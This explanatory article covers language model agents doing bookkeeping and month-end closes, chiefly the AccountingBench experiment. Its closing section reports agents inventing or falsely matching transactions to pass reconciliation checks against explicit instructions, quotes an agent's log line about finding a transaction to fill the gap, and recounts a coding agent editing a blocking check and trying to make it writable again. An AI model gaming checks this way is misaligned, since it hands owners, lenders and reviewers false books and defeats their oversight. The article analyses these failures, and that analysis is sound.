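# Language model agents keeping books and performing the month-end close

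## How books are kept and closed each month

Bookkeeping means recording what a business earns, spends, owns and owes. Companies that report to investors, lenders or a tax authority usually also close their books once a month. Accountants check the month's records against outside evidence, correct them, add entries for income and costs that belong to that month even though the money moves in another, and then lock the period so that later entries do not change its figures. Since 2024, researchers and software companies have tried using language model agents for this work. A language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of writing. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as database queries and accounting software until it determines that the task is done. Tests of these agents are hard to understand without some knowledge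 of accounting, because agents can make several kinds of errors that leave the books looking correct.

### Documents, entries and accounts

A bookkeeper starts from source documents, the outside evidence for each transaction. The US tax authority's guide for new businesses, *Starting a Business and Keeping Records* (IRS, 2024), lists sales slips, paid bills, invoices, receipts, deposit slips and canceled checks. Contracts, payroll reports and bank statements serve the same purpose. The bookkeeper uses these documents to write journal entries, which go into the general ledger. The ledger is the full record of the company's transactions, sorted into accounts such as cash, receivables (what customers owe) and rent.

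Under double entry, every transaction is recorded as a debit in at least one account and a credit in at least one other. The words mean only the left and right sides of an account. A debit raises an asset or expense account and a credit lowers it, while the reverse holds for debts, income and the owners' stake. In an example from the IRS guide, a business pays $780 of rent on October 5. It debits rent expense by $780, which raises the recorded expense, and credits cash by $780, which lowers the recorded cash. A sale on credit takes two entries. The first, made at the time of the sale, debits receivables and credits sales. The second, made when the customer pays, debits cash and credits receivables, and the sales account doesn't change.

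Each entry's debits equal its credits, so total debits across the ledger must equal total credits. Accountants check this with a trial balance, which lists every account's balance in two columns. Luca Pacioli, an Italian mathematician, described something close to it in print in 1494. In a paper ledger, unequal columns meant that someone had made an error. Accounting software now catches most such errors before an entry is posted. Applied Systems' manual page *Journal Entries* requires each entry to have at least one debit and one credit, with equal totals. Oracle's *How Single Currency Journals Are Balanced* describes software that automatically balances an unequal entry if the company's settings allow for the difference, and otherwise does not post it.

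Equal debits and credits show that the totals agree, but not that the entries are correct. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches its exam candidates a list of errors that leave the two columns equal. A bookkeeper can miss a bill, enter machine repairs as the purchase of a machine, charge the heating to the telephone account, swap the debit and the credit, or type $1,000 on both sides for $100 of stationery. In ACCA's worked case, a business owner enters an $8,980 return of goods as a new sale. The columns still agree, but her customers appear to owe her $17,960 too much, twice the value of the return. Fabricated entries also balance, whether they record a transaction that did not happen or are tied to evidence that does not support them. Because the software requires debits and credits to be equal, a balanced ledger is almost no evidence that an agent did the work correctly.

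### Cash and accrual accounting

Businesses use two basic methods to decide which month or year a transaction belongs to. Under the cash method, as the IRS defines it, a business reports income when it receives the money and generally deducts expenses when it pays them. Under an accrual method, it reports income when it earns it and expenses when it incurs them, regardless of when money changes hands. A designer who finishes a job in March and gets paid in May reports the income in May under the cash method and in March under an accrual method. If a business needs an inventory to account for its income, US tax rules generally require it to use an accrual method for purchases and sales, with an exception for certain small businesses.

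Accrual accounting gives a fairer picture of each month but makes the books much harder to check. A bank statement would cover nearly all of a ledger that recorded only cash movements, but an accrual ledger also has entries that match no bank line, some of which have no invoice yet. Payments that do appear on the bank statement still need supporting documents. The IRS warns taxpayers that proof of payment alone does not establish a right to a deduction, and that they should also keep the sales slip or invoice to show that they incurred the cost. A ledger can therefore match the bank exactly and still disagree with its source documents if the bookkeeper guesses which account each payment belongs in without opening the invoices.

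### The steps of a close

The order of a close varies a little between companies. Here is a common one.

The bookkeeper first records any of the month's payments, customer invoices, supplier bills and payroll that are not yet in the books. Much of this information arrives automatically from the bank and from billing software, leaving the bookkeeper to choose the right account for each item.

The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing a ledger balance with an independent record and explaining every difference. Bank accounts are the standard case. Company credit cards work the same way, except that the balance is a debt. Companies usually reconcile monthly because differences become harder to research as they age. GAO's *Department of Defense* (2020), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, recommends reconciling routinely for this reason.

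The accountant then checks receivables and payables (what the company owes its suppliers). For each account, the company keeps a list of balances by customer or supplier, which must add up to the account's total in the general ledger. The accountant also reads the lists to find bills entered twice and invoices that still look unpaid because nobody matched the customer's payment to them.

Adjusting entries come next, and they fall into a few types. An accrual records income or a cost in the month it belongs to when the cash moves in another month. GAO gives the example of payroll when a month ends between two paydays and the company owes its staff for the days since the last one. If it owes three days at $1,000 a day, the entry debits wages and credits a liability for $3,000. When the payroll goes through the next month, the accountant must reverse the accrual, or the same three days will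 count twice. The software that Applied Systems documents can post this reversal automatically at a set time. For prepaid costs, the company pays first and records the cost month by month afterward. Depreciation similarly spreads the cost of equipment over years, so a $3,600 laptop with a three-year life costs $100 a month.

Somebody senior then reviews the result, comparing the month with earlier ones and asking about anything that moved a lot. The answer should be a fact about the business, such as a new office or three new hires. Finally, the company locks the month. The lock is only a permission setting. In the Applied Systems product, for example, users with the right access can reopen a closed month or post entries into it, and somebody chooses whether to give an agent that access.

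The month-end close takes 5 to 10 business days at a typical company and longer at one with several legal entities, according to *The Close Agent* (2026), a personal design sketch for software that would do the job. The sketch classes about 65% of the work as mechanical and 35% as judgment, such as estimating a bill that has not arrived. Those are round numbers from a piece that argues for automation, but the distinction between the two kinds of work is plausible. Recording depreciation is mechanical because the amount is the same every month, but deciding whether a lawyer's bill is an ordinary expense or part of the price of an acquisition takes judgment.

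### A worked example

At the end of March, a small company's bank statement might show $50,000 while its ledger shows $48,950. The online textbook chapter *Bank Reconciliation* describes how to adjust each figure to the correct amount of cash and then check whether the two agree.

| | Bank side | Ledger side |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | $50,000 | $48,950 |
| Payments the company has recorded but the bank has not yet cleared | −$2,300 | |
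| Deposits in transit (recorded by the company, not yet by the bank) | +$1,100 | |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −$50 |
| Adjusted balance | $48,800 | $48,900 |

The items on the bank side need no entry, because they are already in the ledger and the bank will record them within days. The fee requires a $50 debit to bank charges and a $50 credit to cash. The ledger then shows $100 more cash than the bank evidence supports, and nothing in the table explains the difference. It could come from an unrecorded payment, a deposit that never reached the bank, a $250 check entered as $150, or two much larger errors that nearly cancel.

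Even if the two figures had agreed, some transactions could have been missing from the ledger. *Bank Reconciliation* describes an employee who takes $5,000 out of the company's account early in the month and puts it back near the end, with neither transaction recorded in the ledger. The closing balances still match. To catch this, some companies also compare the month's total payments and total deposits with the bank's totals, a procedure called "proof of cash". The chapter also recommends that the person who reconciles the account have no other part in receiving or paying out cash. This advice is relevant when one agent both posts the entries and reconciles them.

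The same company paid $12,000 on January 1 for a year of insurance. That day, the bookkeeper debited an asset account, prepaid insurance, and credited cash. At the end of each month, the bookkeeper makes an entry moving $1,000 from prepaid insurance to insurance expense. By the end of March, the expense account shows $3,000 and the asset account shows $9,000 for the nine months of coverage left. Under the cash method, the company would have recorded the whole $12,000 as a January expense.

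If the bookkeeper forgets the March entry, March profit is $1,000 too high and the books show $10,000 of prepaid insurance instead of $9,000. Debits still equal credits, and the bank reconciliation is unaffected because the entry doesn't involve cash. Only a comparison with the policy, or with a schedule based on it, reveals the mistake.

### What carries over

Accountants use the word "close" for both the monthly routine and a yearly reset of the income and expense accounts. Those accounts add up over the year and then go back to zero, and the year's profit or loss moves into the owners' stake. In the example, insurance expense reaches $12,000 on December 31 and starts from zero on January 1. Assets, debts and the owners' stake never reset, so the cash balance at midnight on March 31 is April's opening balance, and the $9,000 of prepaid insurance also carries over. Lumen Learning's teaching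 text *Closing Entries* notes that QuickBooks, a widely used bookkeeping program, posts no closing entries for the yearly reset and produces its reports as though somebody had closed the earlier periods.

The effect of an error depends on which account it is in. A phone bill recorded in the heating account distorts two lines of one year's report and drops out of the running balances at year end. A wrong figure for cash, receivables or prepaid insurance becomes the next month's opening balance, so errors can compound over many closes as each month's work builds on the last.

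### Differences that nobody can explain

An entry made only to remove an unexplained difference is called a plug. The best-documented plugs are in the accounts of the US Department of Defense, whose components must reconcile their cash balances every month with the Treasury, the government's bank. GAO found that in the last quarter of fiscal year 2018 the department's accounting service recorded about 36,000 adjustments that forced balances to agree with the Treasury's, over 17% of the roughly 200,000 adjustments it made at the department-wide level. The service told GAO that it looked into the causes afterwards, but it could not produce evidence of this for the nine such adjustments in GAO's sample involving payments and collections not yet assigned to accounts. Software rules generated more than 90% of all the quarter's adjustments, so automated entries without a paper trail were a problem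 well before language models. GAO still lists its recommendation on finding and resolving the causes of out-of-balance adjustments as open, and the department expects to finish that work in March 2027.

The department's own regulation already ruled out the practice. Under it, a forced balance is not an adequate reconciliation, and a reconciliation is complete only when staff have identified and explained every difference, made someone accountable for it and corrected the records. Ordinary practice is more lenient about trivial differences, because finding the cause can cost more than the amount at stake. But a size limit can miss larger problems, because a small gap may be the net of larger differences that partly cancel out. In the example above, a $100 balancing figure or an invented $100 payment would make the accounts agree without correcting whatever caused the gap.

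A bookkeeper who finds a discrepancy should first investigate it. The IRS tells small businesses to compare deposits and checks one at a time with the bank's list, and to recheck their steps if a difference remains. If the cause isn't found in time, the bookkeeper can record the amount in a suspense account, which ACCA describes as a temporary holding account for an entry that will end up elsewhere. In one ACCA example, a business pays $32 in cash for repairs but gets a receipt for $23. The bookkeeper records $23 as repairs and $9 in suspense, then finds out whether the receipt has its digits swapped, leaves out the sales tax, or is right and the business overpaid.

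A suspense entry can look much like a plug, but it is labelled as an open question that somebody has to come back to. The owner in ACCA's longer case clears a $1,010 suspense balance to nil by tracing each item to its cause. A suspense account that nobody clears is effectively a plug. Frappe, which makes business software, documents a function that fills in a balancing line for an entry, and warns users not to apply it "merely to make an error disappear". If an invoice or payment is wrong, they should correct that document.

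### How an agent does the work

An agent reaches the books only through its harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, limits and instructions. The harness sends the model a text containing the task, the company's accounting rules and a description of each tool. The model replies with a request, such as a database query for all March payments that have no match on the bank statement. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The model then makes its next request, perhaps to open a supplier's invoice or post a journal entry, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. The agent sees only the company data that its tools return, so its entries don't reflect an invoice it never opens. It also doesn't remember March when it starts on April unless the harness keeps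 notes or the earlier text; otherwise it has the ledger as March left it. Designers can also let an agent draft entries without posting them. *The Close Agent* proposes that an agent move from watching to drafting to posting separately for each kind of entry, and that the software test every entry by its amounts, its accounts and the reconciliation that follows, ignoring the model's explanation. It acknowledges that matching balances do not guarantee that an entry is in the right account or month, or that nothing is missing, and leaves those questions to other controls.

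## AccountingBench: one company's books over a year

In July 2025 Penrose, a New York group working on AI for accounting, published AccountingBench, an experiment in which language model agents tried to close one real company's books month after month. Each agent started each close from the ledger it had left the month before, so its mistakes could carry over.

The company sells software by subscription and has millions of dollars in revenue, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), an article for Australian accountants. Penrose measured how far each agent's balances were from a baseline set by a human CPA (certified public accountant, the US professional licence).

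### Data, tools and monthly checks

In *Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, the team's launch note by yunyu lists a year of data from four services. Stripe collects card payments from customers, Ramp issues company cards and pays bills, Rippling runs payroll, and Mercury provides the bank account. An agent had to combine data from all four, which can show the same money in different ways. Suppose 100 customers each pay $50 by card. Stripe might keep $175 in fees and send the remaining $4,825 to the bank as a single deposit. The ledger should show $5,000 of revenue and $175 of fees. An agent that records the deposit as revenue will match the bank but understate both revenue and fees by $175.

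Members of the Penrose team explained much of the setup on Hacker News. They gave the agent a ledger with clean opening balances, the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions, which it could search to see how the company had treated similar items. The agent's instructions described the layout of the database, but the agent had to fetch the data itself with database queries and Python scripts. The transaction records were already processed, so the test left out some of a bookkeeper's ordinary work, such as chasing a supplier for a missing invoice.

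One tool let the agent create new tools by supplying a name, a description, a list of parameters and Python code. The harness made each new tool available immediately. An agent could, for instance, write a tool that splits a Stripe payout into sales and fees, then call it for every payout in the month. The team let the agents decide how to use their tools because it wanted to see how the models would do without much structure.

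The agent was still given fairly detailed instructions: to put every transaction in the right account, to take longer if necessary, and to follow the patterns of past months or explain why they did not apply. The team revised the instructions after watching the models work. Early agents spent much of their effort working out the database's structure by trial and error, so the team added a full description of it. The team also added background on the company, a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. This helped with items such as SAFE notes, under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. A bookkeeper who doesn't recognise one could mistake the cash for revenue or an ordinary loan.

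The agent had to pass reconciliation checks at the end of each month before starting the next. The harness added up the transactions in each ledger account and compared the total with the balance on the outside statement. The difference had to be as close to zero as possible, with some room for pending items such as Stripe's weekly payouts. A commenter on frontpage objected that nobody should accept a difference just because it is probably pending. A team member agreed that the wording was imprecise and said the agent was supposed to identify the transactions that made up the difference. Reconciliations normally require this, but some agents passed the checks with invented or unrelated transactions, so passing did not prove that an agent had done it.

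### Results by model

Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 4 kept closing the books month after month. Those running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped within a month.

According to Penrose's summary, quoted in Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's after the first close. Later, the agents' overall balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. These figures imply overall balances of roughly $3.3 million, so a 1% error would be about $33,000 if the balances were of a similar size at the start. A company with millions in revenue could easily make a profit smaller than that in a month. The early results were good for an automatic system, but an owner relying on them might still have been wrong about whether the business made money in its first month.

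A Penrose team member wrote on frontpage that Claude and Grok did reasonably well for the first few months and got worse as more data came in. One reader of Penrose's chart noted that Grok's accuracy dropped sharply in its last month and asked whether this happened in every run. Nobody from Penrose answered in the thread. The question matters because the team ran each experiment three times and charted only the run with the highest final accuracy. If final scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best of three would on average be about four points above a typical run. The published curves are therefore closer to the agents' best performance than to what a company should have expected from them.

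Some of the errors were ordinary misclassifications. Others arose, according to Public Accountant, because the models recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and they then struggled to correct the resulting errors. Lee, in *AI In Accounting*, a summary of the experiment for a CPA firm's clients, adds that the models had trouble with accruals, depreciation and deferred revenue, and tended to revert to cash accounting. Deferred revenue is money that customers have paid for a service the company still owes them, and it can be one of the larger items in the books of a subscription business.

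### Agents that abandoned the close

Giving up is a poor result in a benchmark, but it may do less harm than finishing the close with wrong figures. Somebody has to deal with a close that is visibly unfinished, while wrong figures can go to a lender or a tax preparer before anybody notices. For this reason, one commenter on frontpage preferred the models that gave up, and wanted an agent that hands the work back when it isn't sure. Another replied that language models are bad at assessing their own certainty. When he asked them whether they were sure, they would confirm wrong answers and withdraw correct ones.

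Both have a point. An agent that abandons the whole month tells its employer little. A bookkeeper who is stuck on three transactions finishes the other several hundred, records the three in a suspense account and asks about them. To do the same, an agent needs to recognise which items are in doubt. It can often do so without relying on its own confidence, by checking the records for problems such as a missing bank line or a duplicate invoice number. Neither the agents that gave up nor those that carried on seem to have reliably handled doubtful items this way.

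The agents that continued also abandoned parts of the work. A team member said that when one of Claude's tools failed two or three times, for example because of an error in its Python code, Claude would often stop using it for the rest of the session. On a couple of early runs, Claude repaired the code but never ran the repaired version and went back to plain database queries. The agent could still reach the end of the month using cruder methods than the best it had available, and a reviewer would not be able to tell from the finished ledger.

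### How a small error grows

Lee's article compares compounding errors to the butterfly effect. The comparison is a little misleading, because the butterfly effect involves unpredictable consequences, and much of bookkeeping in a ledger is simple addition.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from Penrose. Suppose an agent makes new errors worth 1% of the balances every month, the balances stay the same size, and nobody corrects anything. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total after *n* months is *n* times 1%, which is 12% after a year. Now suppose that the errors already in the books also cause new ones, worth 4% of the existing total each month. If *E* is the total error, *e* the fresh error each month and *g* the rate at which old errors produce new ones, then

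*E*(this month) = (1 + *g*) × *E*(last month) + *e*,

and after *n* months the total is *e* × ((1 + *g*)ⁿ − 1) / *g*. With *e* at 1% and *g* at 4%, that comes to 15% after twelve months. It is the same as letting the monthly addition itself grow by 4% a month.

If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of months and is about 3.5% after a year. Correction reduces the total even more. If somebody finds and removes half of the inherited error during each close, the total never exceeds 2%.

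| Assumption (new errors of 1% a month) | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 3.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| All in one direction, and old errors cause new ones worth 4% of the total each month | 3.1% | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| Random in direction (typical size) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| All in one direction, half of the inherited error corrected each month | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

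Random slips of this size would not normally produce a gap of more than 15% in a year. Penrose's figures fit better with errors that go in the same direction, cause further errors, or grow over the months, but they do not show which of these mattered most. A handful of big mistakes could have the same effect, and the team saw individual discrepancies of over $100,000, or about 3% of the balances implied by Penrose's figures.

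Errors are likely to share a direction from month to month because an agent that misunderstands a rule will misapply it every month. If a company sells one $12,000 annual subscription at the start of each month and is paid immediately, under accrual accounting it earns $1,000 a month on each contract. An agent that mistakenly uses cash accounting records the full $12,000 as revenue on the day of the sale. After the first month, revenue is overstated by $11,000. After the second, the overstatement is $21,000, with $10,000 from the first contract and $11,000 from the second. By the end of the twelfth month, the agent has recorded $144,000 of revenue when the company has earned $78,000. The cash balance is correct throughout, but the books now overstate revenue by $66,000 and omit a liability to customers of the same amount.

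Other errors disappear from the balances without anyone correcting them. If an agent forgets to accrue $3,000 of wages at the end of March, March profit is $3,000 too high and April profit is $3,000 too low, but the running balances are correct again once the company has paid and recorded the wages. A score based on year-end balances would miss this error, which would mislead a manager comparing March with April. So the 15% figure probably understates some problems with the monthly reports, even if it is a fair measure of how wrong the accounts were by year-end.

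The Penrose team described how old errors caused new ones. In the first month the agents could trace discrepancies fairly well, because the opening balances were right and any difference had to come from that month's work. In later months an agent might find that a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. According to the team member who described this on frontpage, the agents kept using their tools but could not make sense of the results. They tended either to do nothing or to make a first pass through the data without removing duplicates. As errors built up, each month became harder to process than the last.

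For example, suppose the ledger's cash is $100,000 too high when May begins, and the agent's mistakes in May add another $1,200. At the end of May, the ledger and the bank differ by $101,200. If the ledger had been correct at the start of the month, the agent would have had only $1,200 to explain, and a short list of May transactions might have explained it. Instead, the agent has to find May's mistakes within a gap more than 80 times as large, most of which arose before May.

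An experienced accountant could still separate the two. A proof of cash leaves the opening balance aside, so it would show a difference of $1,200 for May. The accountant could then correct May and go back for the $100,000 later. The agents had the bank data and could write any Python code, so they could probably have used this method. They seem to have struggled less because they lacked tools than because they didn't stop, work out which month a discrepancy came from, and deal with the old part separately.

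### When earlier entries replace the evidence

Errors can also spread when a model chooses the wrong account, even if this produces no wrong balance that a reconciliation would catch. In one example from Penrose's page, discussed by a commenter on frontpage, Claude recorded a hosting cost as a software subscription. A software company pays for hosting to keep its product running for customers, so the expense belongs in cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what the company sells. The commenter thought the test was unfair. He used the hosting firm Vercel as an example, saying an outside accountant would have to ask what it was. A team member replied that the eight months of history included similar payments recorded in the right account, and that the models often, but not always, followed those examples.

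Following precedent is sensible while the precedents are the company's own, but every close adds entries written by the agent, and the instruction to follow past patterns covers those too. Suppose a company pays Vercel $2,000 a month, and the agent records the first payment as a software subscription instead of a cost of sales. In month four, it searches the ledger for earlier Vercel payments and finds eight correct entries and three incorrect ones of its own. If it copies the most recent entries, it repeats the mistake. From month ten, its own entries outnumber the correct ones, so an agent that follows the majority will also repeat the mistake, and precedent will appear to support it more strongly. If the error continues all year, $24,000 ends up in the wrong account. Total profit is unaffected because both accounts are expenses, but gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of sales),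 which investors in software companies watch closely, is $24,000 too high.

This is drift from source documents, in which the agent bases each new entry on an older one instead of the invoice or payment record that should decide it. The agent's notes may make the drift worse. Penrose's harness gave the agent access to past decisions and comments, so in month four it could take an explanation written for a wrong entry in month one as guidance. Penrose's team describes feedback through wrong balances but does not trace a misclassification from one month to the next. The spread of errors through precedent is therefore an inference from the instructions and the design, though a fairly safe one because the agents were told to rely on precedent.

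*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) provides separate evidence that agents' own records are a poor substitute for the originals. It examines files that agents wrote to remember earlier conversations. In its accounting problems, where people share expenses, the agents' most common error was leaving out transactions, but they also entered some twice and made some up. One file produced with Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a payment with the note "sandwich", although that word appears nowhere in the conversation and no real transaction had that payer and amount. The problems are small and include no bank statement to compare against, so the error rates can't be carried over to a company's books. But the same kinds of errors occur in bookkeeping, and an agent that later reads only its own file has no way to notice them.

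A harness could limit this kind of drift by marking which entries a person has approved and letting the agent use only those as precedents. It could also require the agent to open the underlying record for a sample of recurring payments each month. Neither measure would require a better model, but both would take some of a person's time, and saving that time is the main reason to use an agent.

### How far the result can be trusted

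Long texts often make language models less reliable, and a year of accounting produces a lot of text. Penrose reduced this problem by clearing the agent's working text every month, so the agent began April with fresh instructions and had to look up March through its tools. The team concluded that text length alone didn't explain the failures. That seems right, but the design doesn't isolate the effect of compounding errors, because later months also came with a longer history to search and the company may have become more complicated during the year. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the tenth month twice, once with its own books for the first nine months and once with the CPA's. The difference between the results would measure the effect of inherited errors. The team's comments don't mention such a run.

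*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes AccountingBench as a test against a human CPA on one real software company, and each part of that description limits what the results can show. A restaurant with cash sales, a manufacturer with inventory or a builder with long contracts would raise different and perhaps worse problems. Subscription businesses have clean electronic records for nearly everything, but their deferred revenue is awkward to account for. The CPA's books are also one professional's answer, and two good accountants can reasonably differ on the useful life of a laptop or the size of an estimated bill. Without knowing how far apart two CPAs would be on this company, it is hard to tell whether a gap of 1% after the first month reflects errors or judgment, though a gap of 15% is much too large for judgment to explain.

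The data are private, so nobody outside Penrose can check the scoring, try a different harness or see how much the three runs varied. A company has obvious reasons not to publish a year of its payroll and bank records. Several people on frontpage asked whether Penrose would release the data, one suggesting an anonymized version, but none got a reply.

Penrose also had a commercial interest in the subject. If general-purpose models fail at bookkeeping when left largely to themselves, the case for building specialised software around them is stronger, and the team said it was fairly sure that a much more rigid harness would raise the scores. This interest isn't a reason to disbelieve the results, which also reflect badly on AI accounting in general. But the experiment tested a deliberately loose arrangement, so its scores are a poor guide to the performance of a product that restricts which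 accounts an agent may use or sends doubtful items to a person.

One commenter made a broader version of this complaint, arguing that accountants divide their work into roles and checkpoints because complexity builds up quickly, so it makes little sense to ask one model to do the whole job without them. Another replied that a benchmark every model passes is useless for comparing models. The reply is fair, but the complaint still holds in practice, because most companies that close their books every month have somebody review the result. In the arithmetic above, a reviewer who catches only half of the inherited error each month keeps the total at 2% instead of 12%. AccountingBench gives an idea of what happens to books that no person corrects for a year. Few businesses would knowingly allow that, though a small one with no accountant on staff might let it happen.

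### Later models

The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public rerun of AccountingBench with these newer models, so it is unknown whether a current agent would still be 15% off after a year. Newer models do better on many kinds of long task, but the best model Benchek and colleagues tested in 2026 met only 56.4% of the grading criteria on separate month-end tasks. There is therefore little reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

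Moriarity (2026) describes the nearest thing to a follow-up, an informal test, in *Claude is my accountant now*. He took the idea from Penrose and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to prepare the 2025 accounts of a small software business he owns with a partner. His first attempt failed because the double-entry bookkeeping program he had written for Claude was unreliable, and Claude gave up on it after a while. He then put the year's bank and Stripe records in an empty folder, described the business in a few lines and let Claude choose its own method. Claude asked about the ownership, the opening balances and a $300 payment it could not identify, and produced the reports in under six minutes. The closing cash of $2,728.70 matched the bank and Stripe balances exactly.

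This is a good result for a job that had taken him a few hours each year, and a careful bookkeeper would have asked the same question about the $300 payment. But the task was much easier than Penrose's. The business had revenue of about $20,000, two accounts and 398 customer charges. Claude saw the whole year at once, so it never had to start a month from its own earlier books, and errors could not compound. Moriarity says he got the same result with a business that has far more transactions, but he gives no figures.

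The match also tests only the cash. He had asked for accrual accounting, but the two partners' closing capital in Claude's summary, $1,364.35 each, adds up to exactly the closing cash. On those figures, the business either had no receivables, prepaid expenses or debts, or what it owed exactly offset the other two. That may well be true of such a small firm, but the summary would look the same if Claude had treated every charge as revenue on the day it went through, and the bank balance would still have matched.

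## Balancing figures and invented transactions that make accounts agree

According to Penrose's report on AccountingBench, as quoted by readers on frontpage, Claude and Grok kept trying to pass the monthly reconciliation checks until something worked, even if that meant inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones. The instructions forbade this. A member of the Penrose team said that the ban made it less frequent at first, but that the models eventually ignored it.

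One line from an agent's log suggests how this happened. While struggling with sign errors (adding amounts it should have subtracted, or the reverse), the agent wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." It was looking for a transaction of the right amount when it should have been looking for the cause of the difference. The team's comments don't include the number or size of such entries, so it is unclear how much of the year-end error came from them.

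### Four ways to close a $100 gap

In the worked example from March, the ledger showed $48,900 of cash and the adjusted bank balance was $48,800. Suppose the bookkeeper entered a customer's $100 payment twice. Each entry debited cash and credited receivables, so the ledger shows $100 too much cash and the customer owing $100 too little. The correct fix is to reverse the second entry by debiting receivables $100 and crediting cash $100.

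An agent that hasn't found the duplicate can still make the two figures agree. It could move the $100 to a suspense account, or post a plug by charging it to miscellaneous expense. It could make a false match, such as by listing a real $100 deposit that reached the bank in February as a March deposit still in transit, which raises the bank side to $48,900 without a new ledger entry. Or it could fabricate an entry for a payment that never happened, such as $100 to an office supplier.

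| Action | Entry in the ledger | Cash | Receivables | March profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the duplicate | Debit receivables, credit cash | Right | Right | Right |
| Suspense entry | Debit suspense, credit cash | Right | $100 too low | Right |
| Plug | Debit miscellaneous expense, credit cash | Right | $100 too low | $100 too low |
| False match | None | $100 too high | $100 too low | Right |
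| Fabricated payment | Debit office supplies, credit cash | Right | $100 too low | $100 too low |

All five would pass a check that compares only the two totals. The suspense entry doesn't fix receivables either, but it leaves a visible sign that something is wrong. The plug and the fabricated payment have the same effect on cash, receivables and profit, but the fabricated payment is worse because it gives a reviewer a false explanation. A reviewer would probably ask about an entry labeled "miscellaneous, to agree to bank" but probably not about one labeled "printer paper, March 14".

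The false match is also likely to cause trouble in April. The February deposit will not arrive at the bank a second time, so the agent will have to list it as in transit again, find another false match, or deal with the original discrepancy.

The missing $100 of receivables can also cause a new discrepancy. If the company billed the customer $300 and has received $100, the customer owes $200 but the ledger shows $100. When the customer pays the remaining $200, the ledger will show −$100, as though the company owed the customer money. If the original $100 difference is still in suspense, a bookkeeper could notice that the two amounts cancel and trace both to the duplicate receipt. If it was plugged instead, the offsetting $100 is somewhere in March's expenses, and an agent might close the new gap with another plug.

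### Why false matches are easy to find

Suppose a company has twenty unmatched items averaging $500. An agent can include or leave out each one, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The items add up to $10,000, so there are also about a million possible totals to the cent. On average, about one combination matches any given total by chance. With thirty items, there are about a billion combinations and 1.5 million possible totals, or about 700 combinations per total.

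These are averages, and totals near the middle of the range have more combinations than those at the ends. If half of the items are receipts and half are payments, they partly cancel, so the middle of the range is close to zero and small gaps are the easiest to explain falsely. If the amounts are spread evenly up to $1,000, such a list of twenty items will have roughly three combinations that total exactly $100.00, and a list of thirty will have roughly 2,700. Real prices make coincidences even more likely, because a subscription business may have hundreds of charges for the same amount.

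The agent in the log was looking for a single past transaction, which is less likely to match by chance than a pair. If the ledger had 2,400 earlier transactions with amounts spread evenly up to $1,000, there would be about a 2% chance that one of them matched a particular gap to the cent. But those transactions form 2.9 million pairs, an average of about 14 for every possible total. Penrose's agents could have searched every pair in seconds with a short Python script.

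An exact match is therefore weak evidence if the agent found it by trying many combinations. Matching names, dates and invoice numbers make it much stronger. If only three of the thirty items involve the right customer, they form seven combinations, and the chance that one of them equals a given total is about 1 in 20,000. Some genuine matches involve many items, such as a Stripe deposit made up of 100 customer charges. For these, the agent should take the list of charges from Stripe's record of the payout instead of looking for charges that happen to add up.

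### Why agents do it

A commenter on frontpage argued that when a computer can test a requirement with little computation, it doesn't matter how much junk a model produces, because the model can keep trying until it passes. That is true only if wrong answers fail the test. Suppose each attempt at the $100 gap has a 5% chance of finding the duplicate receipt, a 10% chance of finding a false fix that passes, and an 85% chance of failing. An agent that tries once leaves a false fix in the books 10% of the time. An agent that keeps trying until it passes does so two-thirds of the time, because it replaces visible failures with passes that are more often false than correct.

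Penrose's agents also had few alternatives. The team's comments mention no way to label an unexplained difference and carry it into the next month. One team member did say agents could also deal with differences through "appropriate journal entries or other adjustments". An accountant would take "appropriate" to mean that evidence supports the entry, which a check on totals can't verify.

Errors carried over from earlier months probably made the problem worse, because the current month's transactions could not explain them. The agent would have had to correct the earlier months, report the problem, or enter something false. This may also be why the ban on gaming the checks became less effective over time. An agent could pass the checks and obey the ban in the first month, but later it often couldn't do both, and the harness enforced only the checks.

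Coding agents sometimes behave similarly. Another commenter recalled reading about one that kept submitting work with a problem such as failing tests. Its user added an automatic check to block this, and the agent edited the check. When the user made the check read-only, the agent tried to make it writable again. The story is second-hand, but here too the agent could remove the obstacle more easily than do the work.

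Training may also contribute to the false entries. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a fake solution scores as well as a real one, training encourages both. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without really doing the task. A Penrose team member said the agents' errors looked more like reward hacking than pure hallucination, the random invention of facts. The team has not shown that training caused the errors, but it's a plausible explanation.

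It also complicates a proposal from the same team. In the launch thread on frontpage, a team member suggested that reinforcement learning could in principle teach models to do accounting correctly, because accounting is verifiable. It is easy to verify that two totals agree, but verifying that a payment happened and that an invoice supports it takes evidence from outside the ledger. If the training score depended only on matching balances, the model might get better at plugging.

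### What the evidence says about intent

At least one false match seems to have been more than a random slip, since the agent wrote in the log that it would look for a transaction to fill the gap. This doesn't show that the model understood the result was false or was trying to mislead anyone. The text a model writes before it acts isn't a reliable account of what produced the action, and one line is weak evidence about the other runs. The commenter who told the story about the coding agent thought that such models don't understand what is happening or what the goal is.

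Invented transactions do the same damage to the owner of the books whatever the cause, but the cause helps predict what later models will do. If agents invent transactions because they are confused, more capable models should do it less, but if agents do whatever gets them past the check, more capable models might produce false entries that are harder to spot.

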